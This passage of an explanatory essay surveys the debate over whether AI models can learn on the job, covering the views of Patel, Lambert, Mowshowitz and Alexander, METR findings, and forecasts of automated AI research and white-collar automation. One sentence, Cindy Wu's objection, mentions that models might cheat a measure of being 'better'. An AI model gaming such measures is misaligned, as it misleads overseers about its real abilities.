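Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls Patel's complaint "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He knows of nobody who has put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model can easily read. His own newsletter archive came to about 500,000 tokens, by a model's estimate, and would have fitted into an existing context window, but he had never tried it. He expected better tools for managing context in 2026, and models that seem to adapt rapidly by about 2027. He didn't expect these models to learn as people do, and he sees no reason why they should, because engineers developed the Wright brothers' aeroplane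 into an airliner without trying to copy birds.

The aeroplane comparison is a good reply to the claim that a machine must work like a brain, but a weaker one to Patel, because his standard is results. He would presumably accept an editor that relied on notes if it was as good after six months as a human one. Later evidence partly supports Lambert. Better memory within a session nearly tripled one model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and newer models write notes that help them more. But the models Epoch AI tested gained little from playing more than ten games, which suggests that extra context doesn't yet produce steady improvement.

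Zvi Mowshowitz, who also writes a newsletter on AI, thinks much of Patel's trouble is a matter of technique. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggests that Patel collect examples of his rewritten paragraphs and give them to the model at the start of each session. When a programming tool keeps undoing an improvement, programmers can explain the reason for it in a code comment, as they already do for one another. These fixes take little effort and would work for many jobs. His answer to the saxophone story is less convincing. He is confident he could write a program to make a robot play the instrument almost perfectly, but he would then have done most of the learning himself.

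Patel still holds his view of notes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026. He extends his saxophone comparison to an infinite line of beginners, and says that no text they could write together would let one of them play well on the first try. He expects the same to be true of many skills that AI will need at work. This is a direct claim of a difference in kind, because on his account even unlimited notes would fail, but it is less convincing for lessons as easy to write down as the clerk's discovery about the depot.

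The inability to learn on the job may not have been the main obstacle in most work. Greenblatt pointed out in 2025 that models writing software on their own couldn't match a person who had three hours for the task. Three hours is little time to learn a job, so he blamed confusion and poor handling of multi-step work. By November 2026, METR was reporting success on tasks that take a person about a week. As models overcome these other problems, their inability to learn on the job should matter more.

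### Would a new method take long to find?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that general intelligence could be close even if language models can never achieve it, because the delay depends on how much has to be new. His landmarks include neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. The 2024 models came only two years after the chatbots, and they kept the transformer but changed how developers trained and used it. Continual learning might not take long if it needs a change of that size, but it could take decades if it means replacing neural networks.

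The list can't show which of these is more likely, because it includes only discoveries that somebody made. French was already reviewing research on catastrophic forgetting in 1999, and the problem is still unsolved. But companies may not have tried very hard to solve it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that learning after release makes little commercial sense while companies train a new model every couple of months, because a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each upgrade. Another reader replied that companies in a race are surely working on every approach they can think of. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, thought in 2025 that this was the sort of limitation that lasts until somebody finds a trick, as happened with training models to reason.

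A trick could also have a large effect as soon as somebody found it, because the other parts it needs already exist. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes that models store enormous knowledge in their weights and can fit hundreds of pages in their context windows, and that the missing part is a connection between the two.

AI systems might find a method for continual learning themselves. Patel ridiculed this idea in December 2025, saying it was very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on unsuccessfully for most of a century. A commenter explaining the view behind AI 2027 replied that automated researchers needn't learn like children, because they only have to speed up the ordinary work of writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If continual learning were 5 to 15 years away at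 the normal pace, the commenter argued, automated researchers might achieve it in one to three.

By November 2026, progress in mathematics had persuaded Patel to accept much of this argument, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better. Trying thousands of small ideas is therefore more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

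Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody first has to define "better" in a way that models can't cheat. Patel proposed several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. These are sensible measures of general ability, but none tests whether a model improves over six months in one workplace. Testing that directly takes six months, no matter how many AI researchers are available. METR also found models only borderline competent at designing evaluations.

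Researchers might still use short tests to find a method that also works on long ones. Patel points out that the transformer's inventors built it for translation, and it also turned out to be good at writing and producing images. So AI systems that do AI research could plausibly find a way for models to learn on the job, but the evidence is strongest for problems that a computer can check quickly, and learning on the job isn't one of them.

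### Would the economic effects be small?

In June 2025 Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel agreed that models would do many of the tasks, but thought employers would still need people who could build up context. He was already paying a person to tidy transcripts, although a model could technically do it.

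Patel calls it "cope" when people who expect large effects say that new technology takes a long time to spread. He borrows Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that an AI with the same abilities should too. Patel adds that the AI should be even easier to hire than a person, because it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. He concludes that if companies aren't replacing their staff with models, the models must lack something the staff have.

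This is a good explanation of why the freight company still employs the clerk, but it doesn't show that the effects will be small. Mowshowitz argues that businesses would gradually rearrange their work around what models can do, rather than give up because models don't fit jobs designed for people. He also notes how much it costs to train a person. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency that hospitals run at a loss. Few companies have invested anything comparable in preparing a model for one job. Patel's estimate also allows for a loss of just under a quarter of white-collar employment, which would be an enormous change.

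Poor sample efficiency might not limit the effects much either. An Astral Codex Ten reader argued that an agent that learns a hundred times more slowly than a person would be useless, because a colleague would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten. But the commenter who defended AI 2027 pointed out that tens of thousands of copies can gather experience at once. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but 20,000 copies share everything they learn, the group learns a job in a twentieth of the time a person takes.

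The calculation works only if one copy's experience is useful to the others. The commenter's exception was winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars. The freight depot is a more ordinary exception. If the clerk notices the mislabelled pallets after three public holidays, a learner that needs a thousand times as much experience would need 3,000. Twenty thousand copies could watch 20,000 depots, but the pattern occurs at only one of them. Patel also expects diminishing returns from pooling, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand would learn less.

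Even a working method might benefit large companies first. Patel estimates that computers run a large model efficiently only when they produce more than 2,400 replies at once with the same weights. If learning required changing all the weights, each answer from a single user's personal version might take over a hundred times as much computing. A freight company with 60 cases a day would be in much the same position, though a small LoRA-type addition would avoid most of the extra computing.

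### What the forecasts assume

In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI will learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models, but thought seven years was long enough to find one. He also expected progress to slow after 2030, because companies can't keep more than quadrupling the computing power used for training each year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave even odds of flexible learning during use by the end of 2028, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted. He called this their only serious disagreement. Kokotajlo expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then, so an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within months.

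In December 2025 Patel predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people might take another 5 to 10 years, which allowed for a somewhat later date than 2032. Patel assumed that progress would be gradual, as it has been for in-context learning since GPT-3, and that AI can't fully do most jobs until it learns on the job.

In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They mean a system that a company would rather have alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will also be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That would require continual learning either to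 arrive within about a year or to prove unnecessary. Their main evidence concerns the speed of research, not any particular method of learning.

That evidence came from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive model from three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

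A steady speed-up of that size wouldn't bring job learning by the end of 2027. Suppose that at the old pace it would take another six years, until the end of 2032. At 1.7 times that pace, it would take 6/1.7, or about three and a half years, and arrive in mid-2030. For it to arrive by the end of 2027, research would have to average six times the old pace over the coming year. Lifland and colleagues expect research to keep accelerating as AI takes over more of it. Their forecast for all white-collar work therefore depends heavily on acceleration that hasn't happened yet, or on job learning being easier than Patel supposed.

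Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible. That would presumably include learning a job. In the same month, he repeated that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. So he still thinks the same abilities are missing, but has changed his mind about how soon automated research could provide them.

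Other forecasters are more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, but he thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". This fits his earlier view that better context can give models a useful kind of continual learning, though one that might not lead to superintelligence.

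In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the online video game shop, by the end of 2027. Those games are much longer and more varied than the ones in ARC-AGI-3, but the player still gets a signal when something has worked.
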